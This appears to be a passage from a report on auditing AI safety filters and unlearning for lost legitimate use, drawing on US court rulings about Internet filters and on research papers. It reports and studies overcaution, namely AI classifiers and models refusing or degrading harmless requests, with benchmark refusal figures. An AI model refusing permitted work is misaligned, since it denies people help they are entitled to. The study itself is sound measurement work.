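A court that finds substantial overbreadth strikes down the whole law, including its valid uses. Justice Clarence Thomas, quoted in Ballotpedia's *United States v. Hansen*, thinks this takes judges well beyond their constitutional role. A developer that finds the same fault in a classifier does not have to copy that remedy, because it can narrow the classifier and keep it running. The Supreme Court has never said what ratio is too lopsided, so a developer can use the count to inform a decision but not to settle it.

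### How a court measured a filter's mistakes

In 2000 Congress required public libraries that took certain federal money to install Internet filters against obscene images and child pornography. Libraries and their users sued, and a three-judge court in Pennsylvania heard eight days of evidence, mostly about how well the filters worked. Becker (2002) set out the court's findings in *American Library Association v. United States*. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2003, but for reasons that did not depend on how often the filters made mistakes.

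The government's expert, Cory Finnell, studied logs from three libraries. He and a small team judged whether each site the filters had blocked belonged in the category that had triggered the block.

| Library and filter | Period in 2001 | Blocked sites classified | Wrongly blocked | Overblocking rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacoma, Cyber Patrol | August | 836 | 53 | 6.34% | 4.69% to 7.99% |
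| Westerville, Websense | October 1–3 | 185 | 27 | 14.59% | 9.51% to 19.68% |
| Greenville, N2H2 | August 2–15 | 1,607 | 87 | 5.41% | 4.33% to 6.55% |

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate, since the rate in a sample can differ from it by chance. Westerville's interval is wide because its logs covered only three days.

Two other experts had made their own lists of websites. Chris Lemmons, also for the government, typed sexual terms into Google to find 197 sites that a filter should block. He then searched for terms such as "safe sex" and "breast feeding" to find innocent sites that a filter might mistake for those. Chris Hunter, for the challengers, mixed randomly generated pages with search results and sites he had chosen by topic. The judges found both studies "of little probative value" because the lists were neither random nor necessarily similar to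 what library users looked at. A filter will look worse when tested on pages about breast cancer than on pages about gardening, and a librarian couldn't learn from either test how often it blocks legitimate requests.

Finnell's study avoided this problem, since library users had chosen the sites. But the judges thought his rates were much too low and treated them only as minimums. Users knew about the filters and may have stayed away from borderline sites. Finnell also counted repeated attempts to reach a site as one block, which reduced Tacoma's 2,812 blocked requests to 895 sites. He could open 836 of them. He kept no copies of the pages, so when the challengers' lawyers showed him harmless sites that he had marked as correctly blocked, he could only suggest that the sites had changed.

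Finnell had also graded the filters against their makers' own categories, such as nudity, which were far broader than the law's. David Biek, the head librarian in Tacoma, graded one random sample of 786 blocked pages by two standards. He found that 2% of the blocks were wrong by the filter company's definitions and 4% were wrong by the library's own policy, so the measured error rate depended on the standard used.

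If reviewers grade an AI model's classifier against the developer's blocking policy, harmless requests that the policy blocks as a safety margin count as correct blocks. Under the proposed audit, reviewers grade against the hazard specification instead, so these blocks count as collateral loss. The record should still list them separately from mistakes, such as accidentally blocking a question about protein, because a developer may have good reasons for a safety margin.

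Finnell made a different kind of error when he measured underblocking, the failure to block what a filter should. He sampled the sites that the filters had let through and calculated what share were pornographic, which gave rates of 0.6% in Westerville and 1.2% in Greenville. Becker explained the error with an invented example. Suppose library users visit 1,010 sites, 10 of them pornographic, and the filter misses 2 of the 10. The filter has failed to block 20% of the pornographic sites, but Finnell's method would divide the 2 misses by all 1,002 sites that the filter let through, which gives 0.2%. That rate is a hundred times lower because the denominator includes 1,000 harmless sites, which have nothing to do with how well the filter catches pornography.

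### A million sites blocked to reach a few hundred

The library filters were at least designed to sort sites by their content. In February 2002 Pennsylvania began requiring Internet providers to block child pornography when the state's attorney general told them where it was. The providers generally had no practical way to block a single page, so many blocked the IP address of the computer that hosted it, which thousands of unrelated websites may share.

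In *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert*, DuBois (2004) found that the state sent about 470 notices covering some 376 web addresses, and that providers blocked roughly 1,190,000 innocent sites as a result. That total excludes more than 500,000 others on Terra.es, a Spanish hosting service. Both sides accepted that the underlying database gave only a rough approximation. But even if the total was ten times too high, providers blocked more than 300 innocent sites for every address on the state's list.

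Blocks on two hosting services, Digilander in Italy and da.ru, accounted for more than half of the losses, while some other blocks affected only a few hundred sites. One badly labelled topic or one alarming word could do similar damage in an AI classifier. The auditor should therefore group the wrongful blocks by what triggered them, since fixing one trigger may remove much of the loss.

Few of the people affected knew what had happened. Laura Blain ran the website of a community center in rural Pennsylvania. When she could not open it in July 2003, she assumed that her hosting company was at fault and spent days running tests with its staff. Her Internet provider had blocked an address that the site shared with at least 15,574 others. Most providers left their blocks in place, even though 45 of the targeted sites no longer existed. A developer that judges its filter by the number of complaints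 may also underestimate how many legitimate requests it blocks, especially if it weakens answers without telling users.

DuBois nevertheless rejected the claim of overbreadth. The law's text covered only child pornography, which the First Amendment does not protect, and nobody argued that the state had targeted the wrong pages. He held instead that the law failed intermediate scrutiny, because it suppressed much more lawful speech than necessary and the state had no evidence that the law had reduced child abuse. Pennsylvania argued that the providers, not the state, had chosen such a crude method, but DuBois answered that they had chosen reasonably from the methods they had.

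A developer could likewise write a good hazard specification but enforce it with a poor classifier, so the auditor has to count what the classifier blocks in practice and not just read the specification.

### Why most blocks can be wrong when few requests are blocked

The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that are blocked, and the overblocking rate is the share of blocked requests that are legitimate. The two rates can be very different for the same classifier.

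In a hypothetical month, a model receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of which are hazardous. A classifier catches 95% of the hazardous requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others.

- Hazardous requests blocked: 95% of 100 = 95
- Legitimate requests blocked: 0.5% of 999,900 = about 5,000
- Overblocking rate: 5,000 ÷ 5,095 = about 98%

When 5,000 people have legitimate requests blocked, the developer and a critic can both describe the result accurately, the developer by reporting that 99.5% of legitimate requests get through and the critic by replying that 98% of the blocks are wrong, or about 53 harmless requests blocked for every hazardous one.

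The gap comes from the base rate, meaning how common hazardous requests are. The next table, also illustrative, changes only the base rate.

| Hazardous requests per million | Correct blocks | Wrongful blocks | False-positive rate | Overblocking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 5,000 | 0.5% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 4,995 | 0.5% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,950 | 0.5% | 34% |

The crude library filters had overblocking rates of only 5% to 15%, partly because people look for pornography on library computers quite often. Very few people ask a chatbot to help them make a virus more contagious, so even a much better classifier will mostly block legitimate requests.

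Catching more of the hazardous requests would barely lower the overblocking rate, which would still be 98% if the classifier caught all 100. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.0095%, or one legitimate request in 10,500.

The overblocking rate is closer to what the Supreme Court compared in *Stevens*, and by that measure this classifier looks badly overbroad. But the rate gives every request equal weight. Stopping one of the 95 might matter more than answering all 5,000 others, or none of the 95 might come from someone able to do harm. That judgment belongs to the fifth step of the audit. The false-positive rate is more useful to a person who wants to know how often the model will refuse her, and a developer should publish both rates.

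A low rate of wrongful blocks per request can still affect many users. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.5% of legitimate requests at random, someone who sent 200 of them a month would have about a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block. Real errors cluster around certain users, so most people would see fewer and some would see many more.

### What over-refusal benchmarks measure

Outsiders seldom see a developer's logs, so much of the public evidence comes from benchmarks, which give many models the same harmless prompts and count the refusals. According to *Blind Refusal*, the 2024 benchmark XSTest uses 250 safe prompts that share words with unsafe ones, such as "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" OR-Bench (2025) has 80,000 prompts that sound toxic but are safe. The correlation between safety and over-refusal described earlier comes from OR-Bench. Another 2025 collection has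 16,000 similar prompts.

*Blind Refusal*, from April 2026, tests harder requests, from imaginary users who want help getting around a rule that is unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that has a justified exception. One is a journalist working under an authoritarian government's censorship. An AI model wrote the 1,290 cases, and the researchers used automated checks and human review to remove those in which the injustice was debatable. Eighteen versions of recent models refused 75.4% of the requests to evade such rules. In 57.5% of cases the models engaged with why the rule might not deserve obedience, but they often still did not help.

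That figure is evidence that models can recognize a good reason for breaking a rule and still refuse to help, which a test of obviously safe prompts would miss. It does not measure how often models refuse harmless questions, because these users want to break a rule, and some developers may prefer a model that does not judge which rules deserve to be obeyed.

All of these collections resemble Lemmons's list of innocent sites that a filter might confuse with pornography. Researchers chose or generated the prompts because they expected models to mishandle them, so the benchmarks are good for finding faults. They are also good for comparing models, since every model gets the same questions. RefusalBench, the set of biology prompts described earlier, can also show whether a model is reacting to the danger or merely to the subject, because only the level of risk varies within each group of prompts.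 But no benchmark of this kind can show how often real users are wrongly refused.

A model's benchmark score can differ widely from the share of legitimate requests it refuses. Suppose a model refuses 30% of harmless prompts that sound alarming, which is its benchmark score, and 0.1% of other harmless prompts. If 1% of the public's legitimate requests sound alarming, the model refuses about 0.4% of the public's legitimate requests. If 40% of a virologist's legitimate requests sound alarming, it refuses about 12% of hers.

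Published prompts also become less useful as tests, because developers can fix the listed errors. For the library trial, Benjamin Edelman, then a Harvard student, ran more than 500,000 web addresses through four filters and found 6,777 that at least one had blocked, apparently by mistake. They included a Christian orphanage in Honduras and a site about bad breath that all four filters had classed as sexual. He put the list online, and an employee of Cyber Patrol's maker visited the page. When Edelman tested again a few months later, Cyber Patrol had unblocked about 93% of the listed pages it had blocked before.

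That helped the orphanage, but it was weak evidence about the millions of pages Edelman had not tested. A developer can improve its score on a public benchmark in the same way, so the auditor should keep some prompts private and replace them regularly.

### Sampling and labelling real requests

An auditor with access to the logs can measure the rates directly. In the illustrative month, she could draw 400 of the 5,095 blocks at random and have specialists review them. If they judged 392 to be legitimate, the overblocking rate would be 98%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 96.6% to 99.4%. At that rate, about 4,990 of the month's blocks would be wrongful, and dividing by the million requests gives a false-positive rate of 0.5%. She doesn't need to review all million requests to count the legitimate ones, because so few are hazardous that excluding them from the denominator would hardly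 change the result.

The same method cannot find the hazardous requests that the classifier failed to block. Only five of the nearly 995,000 unblocked requests were hazardous, so a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. A developer that divided those five misses by all the unblocked requests would report a miss rate of 0.0005%, when the classifier had missed 5% of the hazardous requests. This is Finnell's error on a larger scale. To measure misses, testers have to send hazardous requests of their own and count how many get an answer.

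Specialists should label the requests, because a general reviewer may be alarmed by Joshua Quick's question about bursting cells with saponin, which a microbiologist would recognize as routine diagnostic work. At least two specialists should label each request independently, without knowing whether the classifier blocked it, and a third should settle disagreements. The auditor should mix in requests that the classifier allowed, to keep the specialists from guessing which ones were blocked.

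An auditor should recheck some of the requests labeled legitimate as well as some of those labeled illegitimate. For the library trial, Joseph Janes, a professor of library science, had 16 reviewers judge a random sample of sites from Edelman's list. If two reviewers thought a site suitable for a library, it was approved without further review. If either disagreed, the site went to more experienced reviewers, who could still approve it. The team classed 67.8% of the sample as wrongly blocked, but as the government pointed out, nobody rechecked the approvals.

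Reviewers should label each request as legitimate or hazardous based on its content, since they usually cannot know the person's intentions. Some requests will remain disputed, so the auditor can calculate the total twice, first treating these as legitimate and then as hazardous, to give a range. She should also save each request's exact text, the classifier's version and the model's response so that another reviewer can repeat the work. If the system falls back to a weaker answer instead of refusing, she should count that separately, because the user loses less than with a refusal.

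The overall rate of wrongful blocks can be low even when they are a serious problem for a small group. The next table divides the illustrative 5,000 wrongful blocks among the people who might be affected.

| Users | Legitimate requests | Wrongly blocked | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease researchers | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |
| Security professionals | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
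| Doctors and nurses | 30,000 | 600 | 2% |
| Everyone else | 947,900 | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| All users | 999,900 | 5,000 | 0.5% |

This classifier rarely blocks most people's requests, but it blocks one in five from the researchers, who may have the most valuable use for the model's biological knowledge. Developers may not know their users' professions, but they could ask volunteers, use the records of people who have applied for verified access, or sort conversations by subject.

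The auditor needs to sample more requests from small groups than their share of traffic would provide. If the auditor checks 100 legitimate requests from infectious disease researchers and finds 20 wrongly blocked, the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 28%. With 400 requests and the same rate of wrongful blocks, the range narrows to between 16% and 24%. If the auditor finds no wrongful blocks among 100 requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Even these ranges are too narrow if one busy laboratory sent most of the requests. The auditor should therefore sample many users, and cover more than the three days of data that Finnell had for Westerville.

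### People who stop asking

Logs record only what people ask, and a filter changes what they ask. Courts similarly worry that overbroad laws may lead people to keep quiet rather than risk punishment. In the library case, the government pointed out that users could ask staff to unblock a site. Becker replied that many would not, because they were embarrassed or wanted privacy, and that unblocking could take days.

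A scientist who has met several refusals may likewise give up on a subject or switch to another company's model, which can make a bad classifier appear to improve. Suppose virologists send 10,000 legitimate requests in the first month and the classifier blocks 2,000 of them, a false-positive rate of 20%. The next month they don't bother with 1,500 of the questions that it blocked, so they send 8,500 requests and it blocks 500. The false-positive rate has dropped to 5.9%, although the classifier hasn't changed and the virologists are getting no more help than before.

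The best time to measure this loss is before the filter goes live. For a month, the developer can run the classifier without blocking anything and record what it would have blocked while people still ask freely. If the danger is too urgent to wait a month, the developer can run it on stored requests from before the launch, provided the developer's privacy rules allow it.

Once the filter is running, the auditor can check whether particular professions use the model less and ask people who stopped using it why they left. The auditor can also compare unverified users with verified ones, for whom the developer has lifted the block. If verified virologists ask four times as many questions about growing viruses as unverified ones do, the filter is probably deterring some questions. Part of the difference may arise because people who apply for access are likely to have more to ask.

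## Measure the legitimate knowledge lost from the model itself

A count of blocked requests misses knowledge that the developer has removed by changing the model's weights. A virologist who needs that knowledge still gets an answer, but a worse one, and she will probably assume the model was never good at virology. The auditor therefore has to test the model before and after the change.

A general test can miss the loss too. *FALCON* (2025) presents an unlearning method and reports its effect on Yi-6B-Chat, a small open-weight model. The model's overall score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 61.9% to 60.3%. But its virology score fell from 47.0% to 31.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Its high-school biology score fell from 77.7% to 67.7%, while its college medicine score did not change.

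The overall score barely moved because only 166 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions are about virology. Even if the model had lost every virology answer it used to get right, its overall score would have dropped by only about 0.6 points. A developer might defend some of the virology loss as intended, depending on the hazard specification, but it could hardly defend the loss in high-school biology that way.

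### Comparing losses at the same level of forgetting

The auditor needs separate tests for the forget, retain and adjacent data defined earlier. Under the bounded virology specification, the forget data would include texts on helping a dangerous virus evade vaccines. The adjacent data would cover vaccine design, diagnosis and outbreak tracking, and the retain data would cover everything else worth keeping, from tax law to French history. The adjacent set needs the most care, because a developer could make a removal look precise by choosing adjacent topics that it is unlikely to damage. The auditor should draw this set from the tasks that the specification exempts from removal.

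Accuracy on questions is the simplest measure of damage. Researchers also use loss, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next word, averaged over the text. If loss rises by 0.4, the model on average gives the correct next word about two-thirds of its former probability.

The figure to report is the rise in loss, or the fall in accuracy, on adjacent data at a fixed level of forgetting. Without a fixed level, a developer could report almost no damage after removing almost none of the dangerous knowledge. Most unlearning methods can be made more or less aggressive, and testing several settings gives a curve showing the trade-off between forgetting and damage. The curve below is illustrative.

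| Rise in loss on forget data | Rise in loss on adjacent data, method A | Rise in loss on adjacent data, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

To read the curve, the auditor finds the row with the required amount of forgetting and compares how much legitimate knowledge each method loses there. The first step of the audit sets that amount by showing how much forgetting it takes to make the dangerous tasks harder. Suppose one developer uses method A at its gentlest setting and reports a loss of legitimate knowledge of 0.01, while another uses method B at the middle setting and reports 0.05. If the hazard specification requires a rise of 0.4 on the forget data, method A's loss grows to 0.08 and method B is the better choice, even though method A's reported loss was five times smaller.

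### When subjects share the same parts of a model

Researchers have long suspected that removing unwanted knowledge from a model does more damage when the model uses the same internal structure for that knowledge and for related knowledge. They call this overlap "entanglement". The suspicion was hard to test because models that differ in entanglement also differ in many other ways.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied it. They trained six models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, were the forget data. Articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science were the adjacent data, and the rest of Wikipedia was the retain data.

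The team trained one model normally throughout. For the other five, they used selective gradient masking, which steers biology knowledge into a small set of dedicated parameters, during the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. To check whether the masking had worked, they compared each model's internal representations of biology passages with its representations of other passages. On three measures, these representations moved further apart as the share of masked training grew. The biggest jump came between 40% and 60%, so the models fell roughly into a more entangled group (40% or less) and a less entangled group (60% or more).

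The team then applied the same three unlearning methods to all six models. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology while still training on retain data. Weight divergence regularization also trains on retain data but pushes the weights far from their starting values. Representation misdirection, or RMU, scrambles the model's internal signals for biology text and holds them steady for retain text. None of the methods trained on the adjacent data. The team tried four to six settings of each method, ran every setting five times, and compared the models where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

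| Unlearning method | Retain cost, least entangled models against the most entangled | Adjacent cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping error ranges | Same order, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |

Because the data and the unlearning methods stayed the same, the differences must come from the models. The most convincing result is for weighted gradient ascent, where the curves split into the same two groups as the measures of entanglement. For RMU, one of the more entangled models did as well as the less entangled ones on retain data. RMU also did so little damage overall that Wybitul and colleagues could not tell the models apart on adjacent data. They read this as a limit of their measurement, not as evidence that entanglement makes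 no difference there.

The researchers acknowledge that the special training may have changed something besides entanglement. The models were also tiny by current standards, and because the team grouped medicine, chemistry and earth science together, the results don't show which subject was damaged most. But the experiment gives an auditor a good reason not to use damage figures from a different model, even one treated with the same unlearning method.

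### How far the damage spreads

The line between adjacent and retain data is somewhat arbitrary, because subjects become less related by degrees. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how damage varied with a topic's distance from the hazardous material. They took 584 topics from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and used a search system to find the Wikipedia articles closest to each. A language model wrote more than 350,000 questions about those articles. The researchers used them to test eight unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

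All eight methods lowered accuracy most on topics near the target. With nearly all of them, accuracy recovered on more distant topics, but two methods caused steep drops at every distance. Earlier researchers tested the same methods with MMLU and reported very little damage.

The removals were also too narrow. Accuracy fell sharply on the original WMDP questions but much less on other questions about the same topics. The models had apparently unlearned the particular test questions more than the dangerous subject itself. A developer that tested only with WMDP and MMLU could therefore overestimate the protection and underestimate the damage.

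Rinberg and colleagues found nearly identical damage curves when they applied the same method to models from different families, and concluded that the curve depends mostly on the method. Their models had not been deliberately disentangled, so they may all have been entangled to a similar degree, which could explain the apparent conflict with the entanglement experiment.

In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) asked whether a developer could predict the damage before removing anything. They sorted Wikipedia passages into 10 subjects and made 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They unlearned each set separately from two models, using three methods, and measured the change in perplexity, which is another way to express loss. If perplexity doubles, the model gives the correct next word, on average, half the probability it did before.

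With gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forget sets, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same subject and 2.4-fold on passages about different subjects. This version of gradient ascent had no means of protecting retained knowledge, so the wide damage is unsurprising. The other two methods did far less damage but also removed far less of the targeted knowledge, raising perplexity on the forget sets by at most 65%.

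To compare such cases, the researchers divide the damage by the forgetting:

damage ratio = log(perplexity after ÷ before, on the tested data) ÷ log(perplexity after ÷ before, on the forget data)

A ratio of 0 means no collateral damage, and 1 means that the tested data was damaged as much as the target. The formula gives 0.81 for the same subject and 0.54 for different subjects when applied to the averages for gradient ascent. An auditor also needs the full curve, because the ratio can change with a method's setting. In the illustrative table above, method A has a ratio of 0.05 at its gentlest setting and 0.42 at its harshest.

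Perplexity can also overstate what users would notice. On multiple-choice questions about the same passages, accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points for the forget sets, 3.6 for the same subject and 2.9 for different subjects. The order was the same as for perplexity, but the losses looked much smaller.

To predict the damage, Su and colleagues trained simple statistical models on 80 features of the texts, such as their length and variety. The most informative feature was the distance in meaning between the forget set and the tested set, and closer sets were damaged more. On subjects the models had not been trained on, the rank correlation between predicted and actual damage reached 0.93 for gradient ascent in one analysis, but only 0.54 in another that used Llama. Even predictions at the lower accuracy could help a developer decide which neighbouring subjects to test first or protect with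 extra training, but the developer would still need to run the test afterwards.

### Looking for losses that ordinary tests miss

An auditor can only test the subjects she thinks of. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for subjects she would miss. It defines a knowledge hole as a sensible question that the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly, and that cannot be answered from the forget data. The last condition excludes knowledge that the developer meant to remove.

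To find holes near the target, the team had a language model write harmless questions about keywords from the forget data. To find more distant holes, they trained another model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for varied, valid questions that the unlearned model answered badly. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete answer or gibberish.

| Unlearning method | MMLU before | MMLU after | Keyword questions scoring 1 after unlearning | Searched questions scoring 1 after unlearning |
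|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 58.5% | 57.4% | 45.7% | 98.7% |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing retained answers | 53.5% | 51.6% | 75.2% | 89.4% |

Before unlearning, none of the keyword answers and at most 0.6% of the searched answers scored 1. After RMU removed hazardous biology knowledge, the model could not coherently explain how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry.

The 98.7% figure for RMU comes from a final set of 75 questions, 74 of which scored 1. The researchers kept only questions that had already produced the worst answers, so the figure does not mean that the model fails on nearly all harmless questions. Like the hand-picked websites in the library filter case, these questions prove that failures exist but do not show how often users meet them. The keyword questions are better evidence of frequency, because the researchers wrote them without looking for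 failures in a particular model, but they are still not a sample of real requests.

Repairing the holes was difficult. After one form of gradient ascent had removed a set of harmful answers, Ko and colleagues retrained the model on the questions it had failed. Its answers improved, but 10% of its responses to the forgotten prompts became harmful again, and 90% did with a different kind of retraining. The team also tried adding the failed questions to the retain data and repeating the unlearning from the start. Harmful answers stayed at zero, but a new search found new holes every time. An auditor who tests a repaired model only on the old failures would miss the new ones.

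In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that the retained facts most vulnerable to damage during unlearning are those close to the forgotten ones, so they try to prevent this damage by giving those facts extra protection.

Some requests mix forgotten and retained knowledge. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, give the example of asking whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is a medicine, but it contains botulinum toxin, which could also serve as a weapon. To test mixed requests on a large scale, the team put a question from the forget data and an unrelated harmless one into the same prompt. In a test on hazardous biology and chemistry, a model treated with gradient ascent reproduced 23% of the original model's answer when it received the harmless question alone, but only 6% when it received both. (The measure counts matching words in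 the same order, so a correct answer in different words can score badly.)

Hu and colleagues also replaced one wrong answer in ordinary MMLU questions with a term from the forget data. For example, an algebra question gained the option "Mpro", the name of a viral protein. The correct answer stayed the same, yet accuracy after RMU fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. With the other methods, accuracy changed by no more than about two points. RMU had appeared to do little damage in the entanglement experiment, so an auditor should test prompts that mix subjects before accepting a low damage figure.

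In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) test whether a model can keep the good uses of an idea while losing the bad ones. They built 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless examples around 68 concepts, such as encryption and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information). They trained models on both halves of each pair, then made them unlearn the harmful half. An AI judge scored harmfulness on the bad requests and helpfulness on the good ones. Separation is the difference between the two scores. These are the results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

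| Version of the model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| After gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| After RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained to refuse harmful requests | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained only on the harmless half | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent made the model much less harmful by making it nearly useless. RMU did better but reached only half the separation of the model that never saw the harmful examples. Much of the collateral loss was therefore not inherent in the task. Refusal training beat every unlearning method, although it used extra training examples and the test did not measure whether the harmful knowledge remained in the model.

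An auditor should report harmfulness and helpfulness as well as the difference between them, because a harmless but unhelpful model can have the same difference as a helpful but dangerous one. Kale and Harris left out inherently malicious concepts, such as bioterrorism, so their results apply more to fraud and ordinary hacking than to the catastrophic risks that developers often cite to justify a removal.

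### When some loss is unavoidable

A developer who damages a model's vaccine knowledge while removing a dangerous capability may say the damage was unavoidable. *How Hard Can It Be?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical condition for when this is true of a single, small update to the weights.

The condition uses gradients. A gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises a given loss fastest. Write g_f for the gradient on the forget data, g_r for the gradient on the retain data and Δw for the update. The developer wants an update that satisfies three requirements:

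- g_f · Δw ≥ Q, so the loss on the forget data rises by at least Q.
- g_r · Δw ≤ 0, so the loss on the retain data does not rise.
- ‖Δw‖ ≤ R, so the update is small enough for these estimates to hold.

If the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, almost anything that damages the unwanted knowledge damages the rest too. Chen and colleagues prove that no update can meet all three requirements exactly when

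g_r · g_f > √(‖g_r‖²‖g_f‖² − Q²‖g_r‖²/R²)

Dividing both sides by the lengths of the gradients gives a simpler form. Let θ be the angle between the gradients, and let q = Q/(R‖g_f‖), the required forgetting as a share of the most an update of this size could achieve. Some loss is unavoidable when cos θ > √(1 − q²).

For an example in two dimensions, let both gradients and the largest allowed update have length 1, and let Q be 0.5. The condition becomes cos θ > 0.866, so some loss is unavoidable when the angle is below 30 degrees. Suppose g_f is (1, 0). A careless developer moves straight along it, with the update (0.5, 0). A careful developer achieves the same forgetting with the update (0.5, −0.87), which uses the rest of the allowed distance to move away from the retain gradient.

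| Angle between gradients | g_r | Change in retain loss, careless update | Change in retain loss, careful update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | (0.50, 0.87) | +0.25 | −0.50 |
| 20° | (0.94, 0.34) | +0.47 | +0.17 |

At 60 degrees, the whole loss from the careless update was avoidable, and the careful update improves the retained knowledge. At 20 degrees, a rise of at least 0.17 is unavoidable, so if the developer caused a rise of 0.47, the other 0.30 came from carelessness. An auditor can make the same comparison on a real model, preferably using the gradient for adjacent data instead of g_r, since an average over all retained knowledge could hide damage to virology.

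Chen and colleagues built an unlearning method that uses these calculations to choose each update and stops when further loss becomes unavoidable. They tested it on an image classifier, including a harder version of the task in which they mixed the data to be forgotten with images similar to the retained ones. In that version, only their method noticeably improved either forgetting or retained performance without harming the other, so the competing methods caused some damage that a better choice of updates would have avoided.

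A developer could exploit this condition because it depends on Q. Demanding a lot of forgetting in one update can make the loss look unavoidable when several smaller updates would have avoided it, so the auditor should repeat the calculation with smaller values of Q. Smaller updates may not prevent the loss, though, because the researchers found that the conflict between the gradients grew as unlearning went on.

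The calculation also assumes the loss changes linearly, which is only roughly true. In a test on a language model, one version of the method slightly damaged the knowledge it was meant to preserve, which the calculation had ruled out. Smaller updates fixed the problem.

Most importantly, the result applies only to one update from one set of weights. It cannot show that a long series of updates had to cause damage, or that a model trained differently would have had the same conflict. A developer may prove that it could not remove virology from its finished model without harming vaccine knowledge, and still have to explain why it did not train a model in which the two were less entangled.

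## Compare less restrictive ways to get the same protection

The loss of legitimate use is easier to defend if every other way of getting the same protection would have caused at least as much. American courts check this with a rule that has a strict form and a looser one.

### The strict form

In the 1990s, households that had not paid for adult cable channels could sometimes see or hear them because cable companies scrambled the signal imperfectly. Congress required the companies to scramble these channels fully or show them only late at night. The same law let any household ask its cable company to block a channel. In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down the broader requirement because the government had not shown that blocking on request would work less well.

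The government did have some evidence, since fewer than 0.5% of subscribers asked for blocking while it was the only option in force (Corn-Revere, 2004, *Ashcroft v. ACLU II*). But parents may never have heard of the option, or may have been less worried than Congress supposed. The Court held that the government had to rule out such explanations.

Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court used the same rule to decide a case about the Internet, *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004). Congress had threatened commercial websites with a $50,000 fine and six months in prison for posting material harmful to minors. A site could defend itself by showing that it checked visitors' ages, for instance by asking for a credit card. The challengers said that parents could install filters instead.

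Five of the nine justices kept the law on hold. Filters burdened adults less, since an adult could turn them off, and they might also protect children better. They could block foreign sites, which the law did not reach and which one witness thought held 40% of the harmful material. A commission set up by Congress scored two kinds of filter at 7.4 and 6.5 for effectiveness, and two kinds of age check at 5.9 and 5.5.

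Everyone agreed that filters made mistakes, but nobody had given the trial court figures on how often. The justices held that the government had to prove an alternative less effective than the law, not just point out its flaws. They also declined to ask only whether the law added some protection to what already existed, because almost any restriction would pass that test. By the same reasoning, a developer cannot justify a broad safety classifier just by showing that it catches a few requests that refusal training misses.

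The justices sent the case back for a full trial, partly because the evidence was five years old and the number of Internet hosts had since grown from about 37 million to 233 million. The government lost again, and in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Mukasey* (2008) the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a permanent order against enforcing the law.

### The looser form

Intermediate scrutiny is less strict and forbids only a burden substantially greater than necessary. New York City once required bands at a Central Park bandshell to use the city's sound equipment and technician. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld the rule even though the city might have controlled the noise in a less restrictive way.

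Governments can still lose under this test, as Massachusetts did in *McCullen v. Coakley* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2014). The state had made it a crime for most people to stand within 35 feet of an abortion clinic's entrance. Eleanor McCullen and the other plaintiffs wanted to talk quietly to women going in. One plaintiff estimated that she had about 100 successful conversations before the law took effect and none afterwards.

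Massachusetts said it had tried other approaches without success, but it could not name one prosecution under its existing obstruction laws in at least 17 years, and the last court orders it cited against particular protesters dated from the 1990s. Its evidence of crowding came mainly from one Boston clinic on Saturday mornings, yet the zones applied at clinics across the state. A police captain had said that fixed zones would "make our job so much easier." The Court accepted this but held that the state had to show that milder measures would fail, not just that they would be harder work. In *Bruni v. City of Pittsburgh*, a federal appeals court later read this to require a city to try substantially milder measures, or at least show that it has seriously considered them.

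The justices distinguished an earlier case, *Burson v. Freeman*, in which the Court had allowed 100-foot zones around polling places. Punishing offenders would not have protected voters, because intimidation is hard to detect and police generally have to stay away from the polls. Obstructing a clinic door, by contrast, is easy to see. Someone planning a biological attack, like someone intimidating voters, has every reason to hide it. Punishing misuse afterwards is therefore a weak alternative to a safeguard against biological weapons, though it was a good answer to litter in *Schneider*.

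### When a milder option is available

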